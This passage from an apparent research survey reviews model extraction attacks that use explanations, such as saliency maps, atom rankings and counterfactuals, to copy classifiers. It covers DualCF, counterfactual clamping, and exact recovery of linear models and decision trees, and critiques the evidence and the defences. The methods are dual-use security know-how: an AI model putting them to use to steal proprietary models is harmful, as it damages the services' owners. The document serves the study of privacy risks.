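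Yan, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards explainable model extraction attacks*, use a different design called DTMEA. Their surrogate has a shared layer followed by two branches, one that predicts the class and one that predicts the explanation. The explanation branch helps classification only to the extent that it improves the shared layer, so it could produce accurate saliency maps while the class branch relied on quite different evidence.

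Yan and colleagues found that training surrogates on explanations as well as predictions, rather than on predictions alone, raised accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. The gains on the first two may be small because the prediction-only surrogates had little left to learn. Oksuz and colleagues consider this one of the cleaner measurements of what explanations add, because both versions of the attack share one design. But these are the largest gains from tests of four explanation types, so they overstate what an attacker would typically get.

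*Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2023) presents a second attack, DMEAE, which adds an explanation loss to data-free extraction. According to Oksuz and colleagues, it outperformed the prediction-only attacks DFME and DaST on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using either LIME or Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from a network's last convolutional layer. DFME and DaST have their own training procedures, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the explanations. Simple perturbations of the explanations changed the attack's accuracy by at most 0.65 points, which could mean that the attack is robust to damaged explanations or that it hardly depends on them.

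The third attack, XaMEA, combines predictions with image explanations. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as applicable to both gradients and explanations made by perturbing the input. If the target returns only predictions, the attacker derives an explanation, for example from its predictions on altered copies of an image. Oksuz and colleagues report that such explanations kept part of the advantage, and that the gains were again largest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

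An explanation that the attacker derives from predictions contains no information beyond those predictions. Any improvement it brings comes from using them better or from the extra queries needed to derive it. Suppose that, with the same number of queries, a surrogate reaches 70% on predictions alone, 74% with derived explanations and 76% with the service's own. Leakage from the service's explanations then accounts for only 2 of the 6 points gained, because the attacker could have had the other 4 without them.

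### Matching explanations on graphs

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, apply the joint loss to graph neural networks, which classify objects made of connected parts. Their targets classify molecules, and an explanation gives each atom an importance score. The attack, EGSteal, ignores the size of the scores, because different explanation methods use different scales, and trains the surrogate to rank the atoms in the same order as the target. For two atoms $i$ and $j$ of which the target ranks $i$ higher, the loss is

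$$-\log \sigma(\hat e_i - \hat e_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the surrogate scores them 0.2 and 0.6, the wrong way round, the loss is 0.91. If it swaps the two scores, the loss falls to 0.51.

EGSteal also uses explanations to create extra training data. The attacker removes some of the atoms ranked as unimportant in the target's explanation, or changes their bonds, and assumes that the prediction stays the same. Each query then yields several labelled molecules, although some labels will be wrong if an atom that matters was ranked as unimportant.

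In the main experiments, the attacker queried the target model on 30% of the molecules he held. On the NCI109 dataset, EGSteal reached 86.0% fidelity, compared with 76.7% for the best prediction-only attack and 74.4% for a basic surrogate trained on the same number of queries without explanations. EGSteal's lead over the best prediction-only attack was 9.3 points on NCI109 and between 3.8 and 7.4 points on the other three datasets with targets trained from scratch. Gradient matching in the style of Milli and colleagues stayed within 1.4 points of the basic surrogate on all four datasets, so its large query savings on images didn't carry over to these graphs.

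EGSteal without its ranking loss and extra molecules is essentially the basic surrogate, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the explanations fairly well. But some of the benefit of the extra molecules might not depend on explanations. An attack that altered graphs without using explanations beat the basic surrogate by 2.1 points on NCI109. Removing atoms at random would be a fairer control for the extra molecules.

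The gain also depends on the target's explanation method. The surrogate computes its own importance scores with Graph-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. When the target used Graph-CAM or Grad-CAM, explanations raised fidelity on NCI109 by more than 11 points over the basic surrogate. With raw gradients or two other explanation methods, they raised it by only 3.4 to 4.1 points. Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the target's explanation method, so the smaller gains are probably a better guide to what an attacker can expect.

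On a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, where one class is rare, EGSteal had lower fidelity than the best prediction-only attack, 95.5% against 97.6%. The prediction-only figure didn't vary between runs, which suggests that that attack's surrogates put every molecule in the common class. EGSteal ranked the molecules better, scoring a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative 66% of the time, compared with 60% for the prediction-only attack.

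## Training a surrogate on counterfactual explanations

Attackers can also train surrogates on counterfactual explanations. Each counterfactual gives them a second labelled point, just across the decision boundary from their query. An attacker who sees only hard labels can also find such points, by binary search between a refused application and an approved one. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two applications, whereas getting a counterfactual takes one request.

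The counterfactual can also reveal the slope of the boundary. An applicant to the invented lender who earns £40,000 and owes £10,000 scores −1.5. The closest approved application, by straight-line distance, earns £43,000 and owes £4,000. The changes of +£3,000 and −£6,000 are in the same ratio as the hidden weights, 0.1 and −0.2.

In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) prove that, similarly, the line from an input to its closest counterfactual meets any smooth boundary at a right angle. The boundary can't enter the circle centered on the input and passing through the counterfactual, or there would be a closer counterfactual. It therefore runs along the circle's tangent at the counterfactual, at a right angle to the radius. One answer thus gives the attacker a point on the boundary and the boundary's direction there. For a linear model, these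 determine the whole boundary, and *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) builds on this kind of geometry to recover such models exactly, as the next section explains.

### What else a service wants from a counterfactual

In practice, services usually find a counterfactual by minimising a sum:

$$c(x) = \arg\min_{c}\; L\big(f(c),\, y\big) + |c - x|$$

The first term is large when the model doesn't put $c$ in the desired class $y$, and the second grows with the distance from the original input. Designers add requirements to make the advice more useful, and these change what the attacker learns.

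*Sparsity* means changing as few features as possible. For the applicant above, a sparse counterfactual would leave the income unchanged and cut the debt to £2,500. That point is still on the boundary, but the change no longer shows the ratio of the weights. The attacker can infer only that a pound of debt matters more than a pound of income.

*Plausibility* means the counterfactual should resemble a real record. Real records rarely lie right at the boundary, so plausible counterfactuals tend to be further inside the approved region.

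*Diversity* means offering several different options. DiCE, a widely used counterfactual library, chooses $k$ of them together by minimising

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L\big(f(c_i), y\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}|c_i - x| - \lambda_2\,\text{diversity}(c_1,\dots,c_k)$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of closeness and variety. This gives the attacker points on several parts of the boundary from one request.

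Dissanayake and Dutta compared six kinds of counterfactual on HELOC, a dataset about whether homeowners will repay a credit line. With 100 queries, surrogates trained in the ordinary way had 91% fidelity on test records when the service returned the closest counterfactual. Sparse counterfactuals gave 93%, as did counterfactuals that left four features untouched and counterfactuals that were the nearest record on the approved side. Counterfactuals designed to survive a later update of the model gave 91%. Only C-CHVAE, which uses a neural network to generate plausible records, lowered fidelity much, to 77%. The nearest-record method also makes counterfactuals plausible, so plausibility alone can't explain the drop. Even with C-CHVAE, fidelity was 90% on inputs drawn uniformly from the input space.

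The evidence on sparsity is mixed. In *DualCF*, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) found that sparse counterfactuals made their attack less effective on real data when queries were few. They suspect that changing only one or two features reveals too little about a high-dimensional decision boundary.

A service could also try to move counterfactuals away from the boundary by requiring the model to be, say, 90% confident in the new class. Wang and colleagues tried thresholds from 60% to 90% and saw only slight differences. Neural networks tend to become very confident about their training data, so the probability climbs steeply near the boundary and the 90% point is close to the 50% point. The threshold should matter more for a gently sloping model such as the lender's, where 90% confidence requires a score of 2.2, compared with zero for 50%. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive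 Performance* (2025) tests another defence, generating counterfactuals with a formal privacy guarantee, which a later section covers.

### The first counterfactual attack

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) was the first paper to study this kind of attack, and its method is very simple. The attacker sends a set of inputs to the service and collects the prediction and counterfactual for each. He then trains a surrogate on the inputs and counterfactuals together, treating both as ordinary labelled examples. No query depends on an earlier answer, so he can send them all in one batch.

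They attacked small neural networks trained on three datasets about people. Adult Income has 48,842 census records with 11 attributes, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. COMPAS has 7,214 records of criminal offenders and concerns reoffending within two years. Default Credit has 29,986 records of Taiwanese credit-card users and concerns missed payments. (Of the thirteen extraction studies that Oksuz and colleagues survey, one used counterfactuals against security models, including the intrusion detector that a later section covers.)

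On Adult Income, Aïvodji and colleagues varied what the attacker knew about the training data:

| Attacker's knowledge | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Real records from the same source | 89.0–89.4% | 94.2–94.9% |
| Only how each feature is distributed on its own | 86.2–86.5% | 92.6–93.5% |
| Nothing, so he samples inputs uniformly | 81.6–82.3% | 83.7–85.8% |

The ranges cover settings that differ in whether the attacker knew the target's architecture and whether the service used training data to produce its explanations. Neither made much difference. Knowing each feature's separate distribution was nearly as good as having real records. An attacker could probably get these distributions from published statistics, so the 93% in the middle row is the most informative result. The bottom row may be unreliable, because in two of its four settings the reported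 averages for 500 and 1,000 queries match to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

With real records, 1,000 queries gave about 93% fidelity on COMPAS and 98% on Default Credit.

Aïvodji and colleagues compare these results with a surrogate trained on predictions alone. On Adult Income, it had 8,059 labelled records and reached only 81.28% fidelity, less than the counterfactual attack reached with 1,000 uniformly random inputs. This gap is weaker evidence of leakage than it appears, because the prediction-only surrogate seems to have learned almost nothing. Its accuracy was 76.06%, and about 76% of the people in the census data earn $50,000 or less, so a model that gave everyone that answer would have done as well. Similarly, its accuracy on Default Credit was 77.86%, and about 77.9% of customers didn't default. On COMPAS, its fidelity rose from 71% to 85% when the attacker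 tried several architectures and kept the best, although the labels contained no more information.

A prediction-only attacker with a better training procedure would surely have done better than this. Part of the problem may be class imbalance. Pairing each query with its counterfactual automatically produces equal numbers of both classes, as Aïvodji and colleagues point out, but an attacker with only predictions can also correct the imbalance by giving the rarer class more weight. The experiments show that counterfactuals are enough to train a good copy, but not how much of the copy's quality is due to the explanations.

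Fidelity on Adult Income also rose as the service returned more counterfactuals per query, from three to five to seven. The extra data may explain part of this gain, since seven counterfactuals per query add 7,000 labelled points over a thousand queries. Fidelity tended to rise further when DiCE put more weight on closeness and diversity.

### Why the surrogate's boundary shifts

Treating counterfactuals as ordinary training examples introduces a systematic error. For example, a target model might take one feature between 0 and 1 and approve any value of 0.60 or more. The attacker queries 0.10, which the target refuses, and receives the counterfactual 0.61, so he now has one refused point and one approved point.

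Many classifiers place their boundary as far as possible from the training points on either side, which is called maximising the margin. Neural networks don't do this exactly but tend in that direction. A maximum-margin surrogate would put its boundary halfway between the two points:

$$\frac{0.10 + 0.61}{2} = 0.355$$

The surrogate would wrongly approve everything between 0.355 and 0.60, nearly a quarter of all possible inputs. The counterfactual had located the true boundary to within 0.01, but the training procedure lost that precision because it had no information about which of the two points was close to the boundary.

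Wang and colleagues call this error decision boundary shift. More queries reduce it. If the attacker also queries 0.50, the surrogate's boundary moves to 0.555. Counterfactuals for approved inputs reduce it even more, because a query at 0.90 might return 0.59, a refused point right next to the boundary. The error is therefore worst when the attacker has few queries and the service explains only refusals.

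### Asking for the counterfactual of the counterfactual

DualCF, the attack of Wang and colleagues, obtains a close point on each side deliberately:

1. Send an input $x$ and receive its counterfactual $c$.
2. Send $c$ as a new query and receive its counterfactual $c'$, which has the same predicted class as $x$.
3. Add $c$ and $c'$ to the training set with their labels, and discard $x$.
4. After doing this for every starting input, train the surrogate, keeping each pair in the same training batch.

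In the example, $c$ is 0.61 and $c'$ is 0.59. The halfway point is now 0.60, so the surrogate matches the target exactly. A variant called DualCFX also keeps the original query, 0.10. That changes nothing here, since 0.59 is the refused point closest to the boundary.

The method depends on the two counterfactuals being about equally far from the boundary. If the service put approvals at 0.70 to leave a safety margin but refusals at 0.59, the surrogate's boundary would fall halfway between them, at 0.645.

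Wang and colleagues tested DualCF on two artificial datasets, one with a straight boundary and one with an S-shaped boundary, and on HELOC, Boston house prices and a dataset of borrowers in financial distress. They ran each attack 100 times and gave all the surrogates on a dataset the same architecture and training settings. With few queries, DualCF and DualCFX had the highest fidelity on all five datasets, and their results generally varied less from run to run. Ordinary training on counterfactuals came next, ahead of training on predictions alone. These results are better evidence that explanations help than the comparison by Aïvodji and colleagues. The gaps narrowed with more queries, because enough labels determine the boundary without explanations.

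DualCF's efficiency is somewhat overstated because its algorithm counts starting inputs, each of which requires two explanation requests. A service that charges per request would bill an attacker for 200 requests if he used 100 starting inputs.

Dissanayake and Dutta later reran DualCFX with 100 starting inputs. When the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, DualCFX raised fidelity over ordinary training from 95% to 99% on Default Credit and from 94% to 97% on HELOC. When the architectures differed, DualCFX reached 91% fidelity on HELOC, compared with 92% for ordinary training, and the gap grew to three points with 200 starting inputs.

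DualCF also needs the service to explain favourable decisions. A lender has good reason to tell a refused applicant how to get approved, but little reason to tell an approved one how to get refused. If it explains only refusals, the attacker can't complete the second step. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest this restriction as a countermeasure.

### Treating counterfactuals as boundary points

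Dissanayake and Dutta designed their attack for services that explain only refusals. They change the loss instead of the queries. The surrogate learns from ordinary inputs in the usual way, but for a counterfactual $w$ it only has to give an approval probability $\hat p(w)$ of at least one half:

$$\ell(w) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat p(w) > 0.5 \\[4pt] -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(4\,\hat p(w)\,(1-\hat p(w))\big) & \text{if } \hat p(w) \le 0.5 \end{cases}$$

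This is their loss at its usual setting, and they call the method counterfactual clamping. Suppose the surrogate gives a counterfactual a 0.6 probability of approval. The standard loss for an approved example would be 0.51, so training would keep raising that probability and move the boundary further from the counterfactual. Under clamping the loss is zero, so the counterfactual no longer moves the boundary. At a probability of 0.1, the clamping loss is also 0.51, and training brings the counterfactual and the boundary closer together.

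On the line from 0 to 1, the refused query at 0.10 now pushes the surrogate's boundary right until it reaches the counterfactual. Clamping then holds the boundary there, at about 0.61.

A simpler method is to label every counterfactual 0.5 and use the standard loss. This did worse in the experiments, probably because some counterfactuals are well inside the approved region, and training the surrogate to output 0.5 for them moves its boundary too far into that region.

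The main experiments gave both methods the same 400 queries and the same one-sided counterfactuals, and averaged over 100 runs. These are the results for a surrogate with the target's architecture:

| Dataset | Test records: ordinary → clamped | Uniform inputs: ordinary → clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 91% → 94% | 84% → 91% |
| COMPAS | 92% → 96% | 94% → 96% |
| Default Credit | 89% → 99% | 95% → 96% |
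| HELOC | 91% → 96% | 92% → 94% |

On Default Credit, clamping removed about 90% of the disagreements on test records. Both surrogates were trained on the same explanations, so these gains come entirely from using the explanations better. The gains show that an experiment with a naive attack can underestimate marginal leakage, though they don't measure that leakage themselves.

Clamping does not fully make up for the missing counterfactuals. Dissanayake and Dutta also compared attacks on services that explain both decisions, again with 100 starting inputs and a surrogate of the same architecture:

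| Attack | Default Credit, test records | HELOC, test records | HELOC, uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both sides explained | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| DualCFX, both sides explained | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Clamping, only refusals explained | 94% | 90% | 84% |
| Clamping, both sides explained | 99% | 98% | 98% |

With explanations for refusals only, clamping did worse than ordinary training with explanations for both outcomes. Given the same data as DualCFX, clamping did at least as well. Explaining only refusals therefore lowers the fidelity of the attacker's surrogate on HELOC, although it still reaches 90%. The attacker also has fewer training points, which may account for part of the drop.

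The line example suggests another reason. Clamping corrects a surrogate that refuses a counterfactual, but not one that approves it by too wide a margin. Suppose the attacker has a refused query at 0.10, its counterfactual at 0.61 and an approved query at 0.90. A simple surrogate would put its boundary at 0.50, halfway between the two ordinary queries. It would already approve the counterfactual, so the clamping loss would be zero and the error would remain. A boundary at 0.50 is still better than the 0.355 from ordinary training.

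The method can also lower fidelity if the counterfactuals aren't close to the boundary. With 200 queries and C-CHVAE counterfactuals, clamping raised fidelity on HELOC test records from 78% to 82% but lowered it on uniform inputs from 85% to 78%. An unnecessarily complex surrogate can lead to the same problem. In one COMPAS setting with 100 queries and a surrogate with one more hidden layer than the target, clamping cut fidelity on uniform inputs from 94% to 85%.

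A later paper, *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025), replaces the neural surrogate with one based on representative examples of each class. Its attack is meant for attackers who can make only a few queries and obtain only a few counterfactuals.

### How many counterfactuals determine a boundary

Dissanayake and Dutta also use the right-angle property from the start of this section to prove how quickly the error can shrink. If the approved region is a disc, each closest counterfactual gives the attacker one tangent line, and $n$ tangents enclose the disc in a polygon. Neighbouring points of contact are roughly $1/n$ apart. A smooth curve departs from its tangent by about the square of the distance from the point of contact, so the area between the polygon and the disc shrinks like $1/n^2$.

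With $d$ features, the boundary has $d-1$ dimensions and $n$ points on it are about $n^{-1/(d-1)}$ apart. Squaring that gives the theorem's bound on the expected error:

$$1 - \text{fidelity} = O\big(n^{-2/(d-1)}\big)$$

At this rate, halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many queries with two features, 23 times as many with ten, and 740,000 times as many with forty. But the bound is an upper limit on the error, and real attacks can do much better, so a detector with forty features isn't necessarily hard to copy. In the experiments on Adult Income and HELOC, the error fell faster than this rate.

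The assumptions are also demanding. The approved region must be convex, so a straight line between any two approved inputs never passes through a refused one. Few neural networks guarantee this. The boundary must also be smooth, which rules out decision trees. Fidelity is defined over inputs spread uniformly across the whole input space, but real customers' data is not distributed that way.

Above all, the service must return the closest counterfactual in straight-line distance. The lender's sparse counterfactual only cut the debt to £2,500, so the same construction would produce a boundary at that level of debt whatever the income, giving the attacker a correct point but a completely wrong tangent.

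For ReLU networks, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces, Dissanayake and Dutta drop convexity and divide the input space into small cells. They assume that the boundary is flat within each cell it crosses, so one closest counterfactual per cell is enough to reconstruct it. If the boundary crosses $k$ cells, and a random query has at least probability $v$ of producing a counterfactual in any given one of them, then

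$$\Pr[\text{reconstruction}] \;\ge\; 1 - k(1-v)^n$$

With $k = 100$ and $v = 0.001$, about 7,600 queries guarantee a 95% probability of success. But an attacker can't use this to plan an attack, because $k$ and $v$ both depend on the boundary he is trying to find. Dissanayake and Dutta acknowledge that they have no exact formula for either.

Their last result, which motivates clamping, requires neither convexity nor closest counterfactuals. If the surrogate and the target give equal probabilities at every counterfactual, and neither model's output changes quickly, they can't differ much in between. For example, if every boundary point is within 0.05 of a counterfactual and neither probability changes by more than 2 per unit of distance, the two models' probabilities differ by at most (2 + 2) × 0.05 = 0.2 on the boundary. This fits their finding that targets with steeper outputs were harder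 to copy. The result again doesn't cover decision trees, because their outputs jump, although in practice clamping did at least as well as ordinary training against a random forest.

This theorem requires the target and surrogate to give equal probabilities at each counterfactual, but the attack's clamping loss only stops the surrogate's probability from falling below one half. A surrogate can therefore have zero clamping loss and still put its boundary in the wrong place, as in the example with the approved query at 0.90. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) makes the broader criticism that none of these trained surrogates is guaranteed to be functionally equivalent to the target. It obtains that guarantee for decision trees by reconstructing the target's splits directly.

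## Exact recovery of linear models and trees from counterfactuals

If the service always returns the nearest counterfactual, an attacker can calculate some models exactly instead of training a surrogate.

Take the target from the gradient example, $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$, and suppose the service approves any input that scores zero or more. The attacker submits (1, 1), which the service approves, and asks for the nearest refused input in straight-line distance. The answer is (0.4, 1.3), a point on the boundary. (Strictly, a refused input lies a hair beyond it, but the difference doesn't matter here.) The step from the query to the counterfactual is (−0.6, 0.3). This step meets the boundary at a right angle, as the previous section explained, so it is parallel to the hidden weights and the attacker can use −0.6 and 0.3 as his own weights. The counterfactual then fixes the offset:

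$$-0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 1.3 = 0.15$$

His boundary is $-0.6x_1 + 0.3x_2 = 0.15$. Dividing by −0.3 turns this into $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5 = 0$, the target's own boundary.

After one query, the attacker can predict every hard label the service will return, but not the probabilities, because $4x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$ has the same boundary as $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$ and is twice as steep. If the service also returns a probability for (1, 1), the attacker can work out the scale too.

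### Why the distance measure matters

In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto and colleagues work out how many queries this takes for a linear model with $p$ features. The answer depends on how the service measures distance. These are the counterfactuals of (1, 1) under three common measures:

| Distance measure | Counterfactual | What the step reveals | Queries that suffice |
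|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | (0.4, 1.3) | The ratio of the weights | 1 |
| Sum of the changes | (0.25, 1) | Which feature has the largest weight | $p+1$ |
| Largest single change | (0.5, 1.5) | The sign of each weight | $p+1$ |

The points within a given straight-line distance of the query form a disc, and only one line can touch a disc at a given point without cutting into it. Under the other two measures, these points form a diamond or a square, which usually touches the boundary at a corner. Many lines can pass through a corner without cutting into the shape, so the attacker can't tell which one is the boundary. By the general theorem, one counterfactual is enough whenever the distance measure is differentiable, which means that its shape has no corners.

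With a distance measure that has corners, such as the sum of absolute changes, the attacker collects points on the boundary until there are enough to determine the boundary. The attacker has to choose queries with some care, because different points can have the same counterfactual. Under the sum of absolute changes, (1, 1) and (3, 1) both have the counterfactual (0.25, 1), so the second query would be wasted. A query at (1, 3) returns (1.25, 3), and the boundary is the line through (0.25, 1) and (1.25, 3).

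Otto and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids wasted queries. One query reveals the direction in which the counterfactuals move. The attacker then makes $p$ more queries in independent directions, including that one, and solves the resulting linear equations. This takes $p+1$ queries, or up to $2p-1$ if early queries fall exactly on the boundary.

The marginal leakage from counterfactuals depends on what else the service returns. If it returns exact probabilities, an attacker can copy a model with 40 features using 41 queries and no explanations, as the lender example showed. Counterfactuals with a cornered measure don't reduce that number. If the service returns only hard labels, the attacker could find 40 boundary points by binary search, using about ten queries for each, and get an approximate copy after roughly 400 queries. Exact counterfactuals reduce this to 41 queries, or to one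 if the measure is smooth.

### What the linear theorems assume

All these results require an exact oracle, meaning a service that always returns the true optimum. They also assume that every feature can take any real value, which rules out categorical and yes-or-no features, and that the service can change every feature.

The one-query result also requires the attacker to know the distance measure. Services often rescale features before comparing them. If this service counted changes in $x_2$ at half their size, the nearest counterfactual would be (0.625, 1.75), a step of (−0.375, 0.75). An attacker who assumed ordinary distance would conclude that $x_2$ had twice the weight of $x_1$, when in fact $x_1$ has twice the weight of $x_2$. The method that collects boundary points is more reliable because those points lie on the boundary whatever measure the service uses.

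If the service refuses to change a feature, such as age, the attacker learns nothing about that feature's weight from one query. But he can submit a second application with a different age and see how far the boundary has moved. One extra query for each such feature should be enough, although Otto and colleagues leave constrained counterfactuals to future work.

They also consider an attacker who can't choose his queries and has only old answers. Without recovering any weights, he can still work out which other inputs' classes those answers determine. Suppose a linear lender refused someone on £30,000 and approved someone with the same debt on £45,000. It must also refuse the same applicant on £15,000, because the score falls by the same amount again. With many answers, checking whether they determine an input's class is a linear optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.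 A counterfactual determines the class of more inputs, because every input closer to the query than its counterfactual must have the query's class.

### Robust counterfactuals

Ordinary counterfactuals are fragile because an applicant who follows one but ends up a pound short is refused again. A robust counterfactual is the nearest point that keeps the new outcome even if the applicant misses it by some distance $\rho$ in any direction.

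With a margin of $\rho \approx 0.224$ in straight-line distance, the robust counterfactual of (1, 1) is (0.2, 1.4) instead of (0.4, 1.3). The step is longer but has the same direction. An attacker who knows $\rho$ can reach the boundary by moving that distance from the counterfactual back toward (1, 1).

Otto and colleagues prove that recovering the model requires one robust counterfactual and one ordinary prediction if the distance measure is smooth, and $p+1$ of each if it has corners. They describe this as doubling the queries and adding a layer of privacy. I think that overstates the protection, because the additional queries only return the decisions on the same inputs, and a service that explains a decision normally states it as well.

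The theorems assume that the attacker knows $\rho$. If he doesn't, he could probably work it out using the second query from DualCF. The robust counterfactual of (0.2, 1.4) is (0.6, 1.2), and the boundary is halfway between them if the service keeps the same margin on both sides.

### Reconstructing a tree split by split

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so its boundary consists of flat pieces parallel to the axes. The nearest counterfactual of an input is on one of these pieces, so the attacker learns exactly where a threshold is. The Tree Reconstruction Attack (TRA) of Khouna and colleagues splits the input space at that threshold and repeats the search in each part.

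Consider a small tree with two features between 0 and 1. It refuses every input with $x_2 \le 0.4$. Of the rest, it approves those with $x_1 \le 0.7$ and refuses the others. TRA always queries the centre of a box and asks for the nearest counterfactual inside that box:

| Box | Centre and decision | Counterfactual in the box | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | (0.5, 0.5), approved | (0.5, 0.4) | Cut at $x_2 = 0.4$ |
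| $x_2 \le 0.4$ | (0.5, 0.2), refused | None | All refused |
| $x_2 > 0.4$ | (0.5, 0.7), approved | (0.7, 0.7) | Cut at $x_1 = 0.7$ |
| $x_2 > 0.4$, $x_1 \le 0.7$ | (0.35, 0.7), approved | None | All approved |
| $x_2 > 0.4$, $x_1 > 0.7$ | (0.85, 0.7), refused | None | All refused |

After five queries the attacker has the whole tree. The answer "none" makes the copy provably exact, because it guarantees that the target classifies every input in the box the same way. The attacker can stop early and still have a usable classifier, since TRA gives each new box a provisional label.

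With $n$ distinct thresholds, even an attacker who already knew the tree would need $2n+1$ queries to confirm it in the best case, one per cut and one per finished box. TRA can need many more. If feature $j$ has $s_j$ thresholds, the worst case in the paper simplifies to

$$2\prod_{j}(s_j+1) - 1$$

The product is the number of cells in the grid formed by all the thresholds. For one threshold on each of two features, this gives seven queries, compared with a minimum of five. TRA uses all seven when it finds an unhelpful threshold first. For example, a tree might refuse if $x_2 \le 0.2$, and otherwise approve up to $x_1 = 0.6$ and send anything above that to manual review. The threshold nearest to the centre is $x_1 = 0.6$. Cutting there leaves part of the $x_2 = 0.2$ threshold on each side, so the attacker has to find it twice.

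The gap grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with one threshold each could require 2,047 queries, compared with 21. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method that divides the space this way has a better worst-case ratio, wherever in the box it places its queries.

### Results on trees and forests

PathFinding, which Tramèr and colleagues ran against BigML, is the only earlier attack that recovers trees exactly. It uses no counterfactuals, but the service must return which leaf of the tree each input reached. The attack varies one feature at a time to find the edges of that leaf. Khouna and colleagues set its precision to 0.00001, so finding each threshold on a feature between 0 and 1 requires halving the search interval about 17 times, whereas a nearest counterfactual gives the threshold directly.

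TRA usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding. The difference was smaller for large trees on Adult Income and Student Performance, the datasets with the most features (41 and 43 after processing). This comparison doesn't measure how much counterfactuals leak beyond the labels, because the attacks use different search methods, and PathFinding uses leaf identifiers instead of counterfactuals. A better control would be a version of TRA that locates thresholds from hard labels alone, but the experiments don't include one.

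PathFinding can't attack random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. TRA can, because a forest's boundary is made up of pieces parallel to the axes, like a single tree's, and some single tree computes the same function. On COMPAS, TRA exactly recovered forests of 5 to 100 trees, using 74 to 148 queries on average. The largest forests had about 9,150 nodes, and the number of queries grew only as roughly the 0.38th power of the node count.

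These figures are impressive, but COMPAS is an easy case. The processed data has only five features, three of them yes-or-no, so there are few places to put a threshold and most of a large forest is redundant. If each counterfactual changes one feature, a search that ends after 148 queries has found only about 75 boxes. A forest trained on dozens of continuous traffic measurements could have far more boxes, and the COMPAS results give no reason to expect that a similar number of queries would be enough.

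Surrogates trained on counterfactuals also did well on these forests, reaching 98% to 100% fidelity with 3,000 queries. TRA's advantage here was that it needed fewer queries and guaranteed exact recovery. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a test set of ordinary records can miss whole branches of a tree, so a high fidelity score doesn't prove that two trees are the same.

### Would a real service answer such queries?

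*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that use LIME and SHAP, objects that TRA needs the nearest counterfactual within a box the attacker chooses, an assumption "rarely satisfied by deployed XAI APIs". It doesn't cite a survey of services, but the objection is plausible. In the TRA experiments, the researchers generated the counterfactuals with OCEAN, an optimisation program they ran with full access to the target.

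The method depends on the box. In the example, the second query is restricted to the region $x_2 \le 0.4$. Without the restriction, the service would return (0.5, 0.4) again, which reveals only a threshold the attacker already knows. He would learn that inputs near (0.5, 0.2) are refused, but not that the whole region is, and would have to cover the rest with more queries, which quickly becomes infeasible in high dimensions.

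A service might offer something close to a box for good reasons, though. Customers can't change their age and may be unable to raise their income beyond a certain point, so useful advice has to respect those limits. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver that accepts fixed features, one-way changes and restricted ranges. If an interface let customers set their own ranges, an attacker could use them to specify his boxes. A service could avoid this by setting the ranges itself.

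Whether services can afford to return exact optima depends on the model. For a linear model with real-valued features and straight-line distance, it takes one line of arithmetic:

$$(1, 1) - \frac{1.5}{2^2 + (-1)^2}\,(2, -1) = (0.4, 1.3)$$

The assumption is therefore easiest to meet for the models that an attacker can recover from a single answer. These include linear models, which banks often use because regulators want decisions they can follow.

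For other models, the nearest counterfactual can be much harder to find. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews the theory and concludes that the problem is computationally hard for ensembles and for most single models, with decision trees among the exceptions. In some settings, even getting within a fixed factor of the optimum is hard. Most existing methods return a valid counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

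Hardness results describe the worst case, however, and solvers can often handle practical cases. Khouna, Emine and colleagues compared several exact methods on three types of tree ensemble and ten datasets, including one of spam emails and one on phishing. They also explain why services might want exact answers. Approximate methods can recommend changes more than ten times larger than necessary, and they give some customers much worse advice than others. A lender that used exact methods to fix this unfairness would also be building the oracle that TRA requires.

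### What approximate counterfactuals leave

For a linear model, only the precision changes much. Suppose the service returns (0.1, 1.2) for the query (1, 1). This point is refused, but it is neither the nearest refused point nor on the boundary, so its direction from the query is useless. The attacker can still use hard labels to search between the two points and approach the crossing at (0.325, 1.15). By repeating this for $p$ suitable pairs, he can locate the boundary as precisely as he likes, using about ten extra labels per pair. The counterfactual then does little more than supply an example of the other class, which he could often find without an explanation.

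Khouna and colleagues usually got higher fidelity when they trained surrogates on approximate counterfactuals from DiCE, which aren't guaranteed to be the nearest, than on exact ones from OCEAN. They attribute this to DiCE's greater variety. The boundary shift described in the previous section probably contributes too. Tree learners also put a threshold midway between neighbouring examples, so a counterfactual well inside the other class can leave the surrogate's threshold closer to the true one than a counterfactual right at the boundary would.

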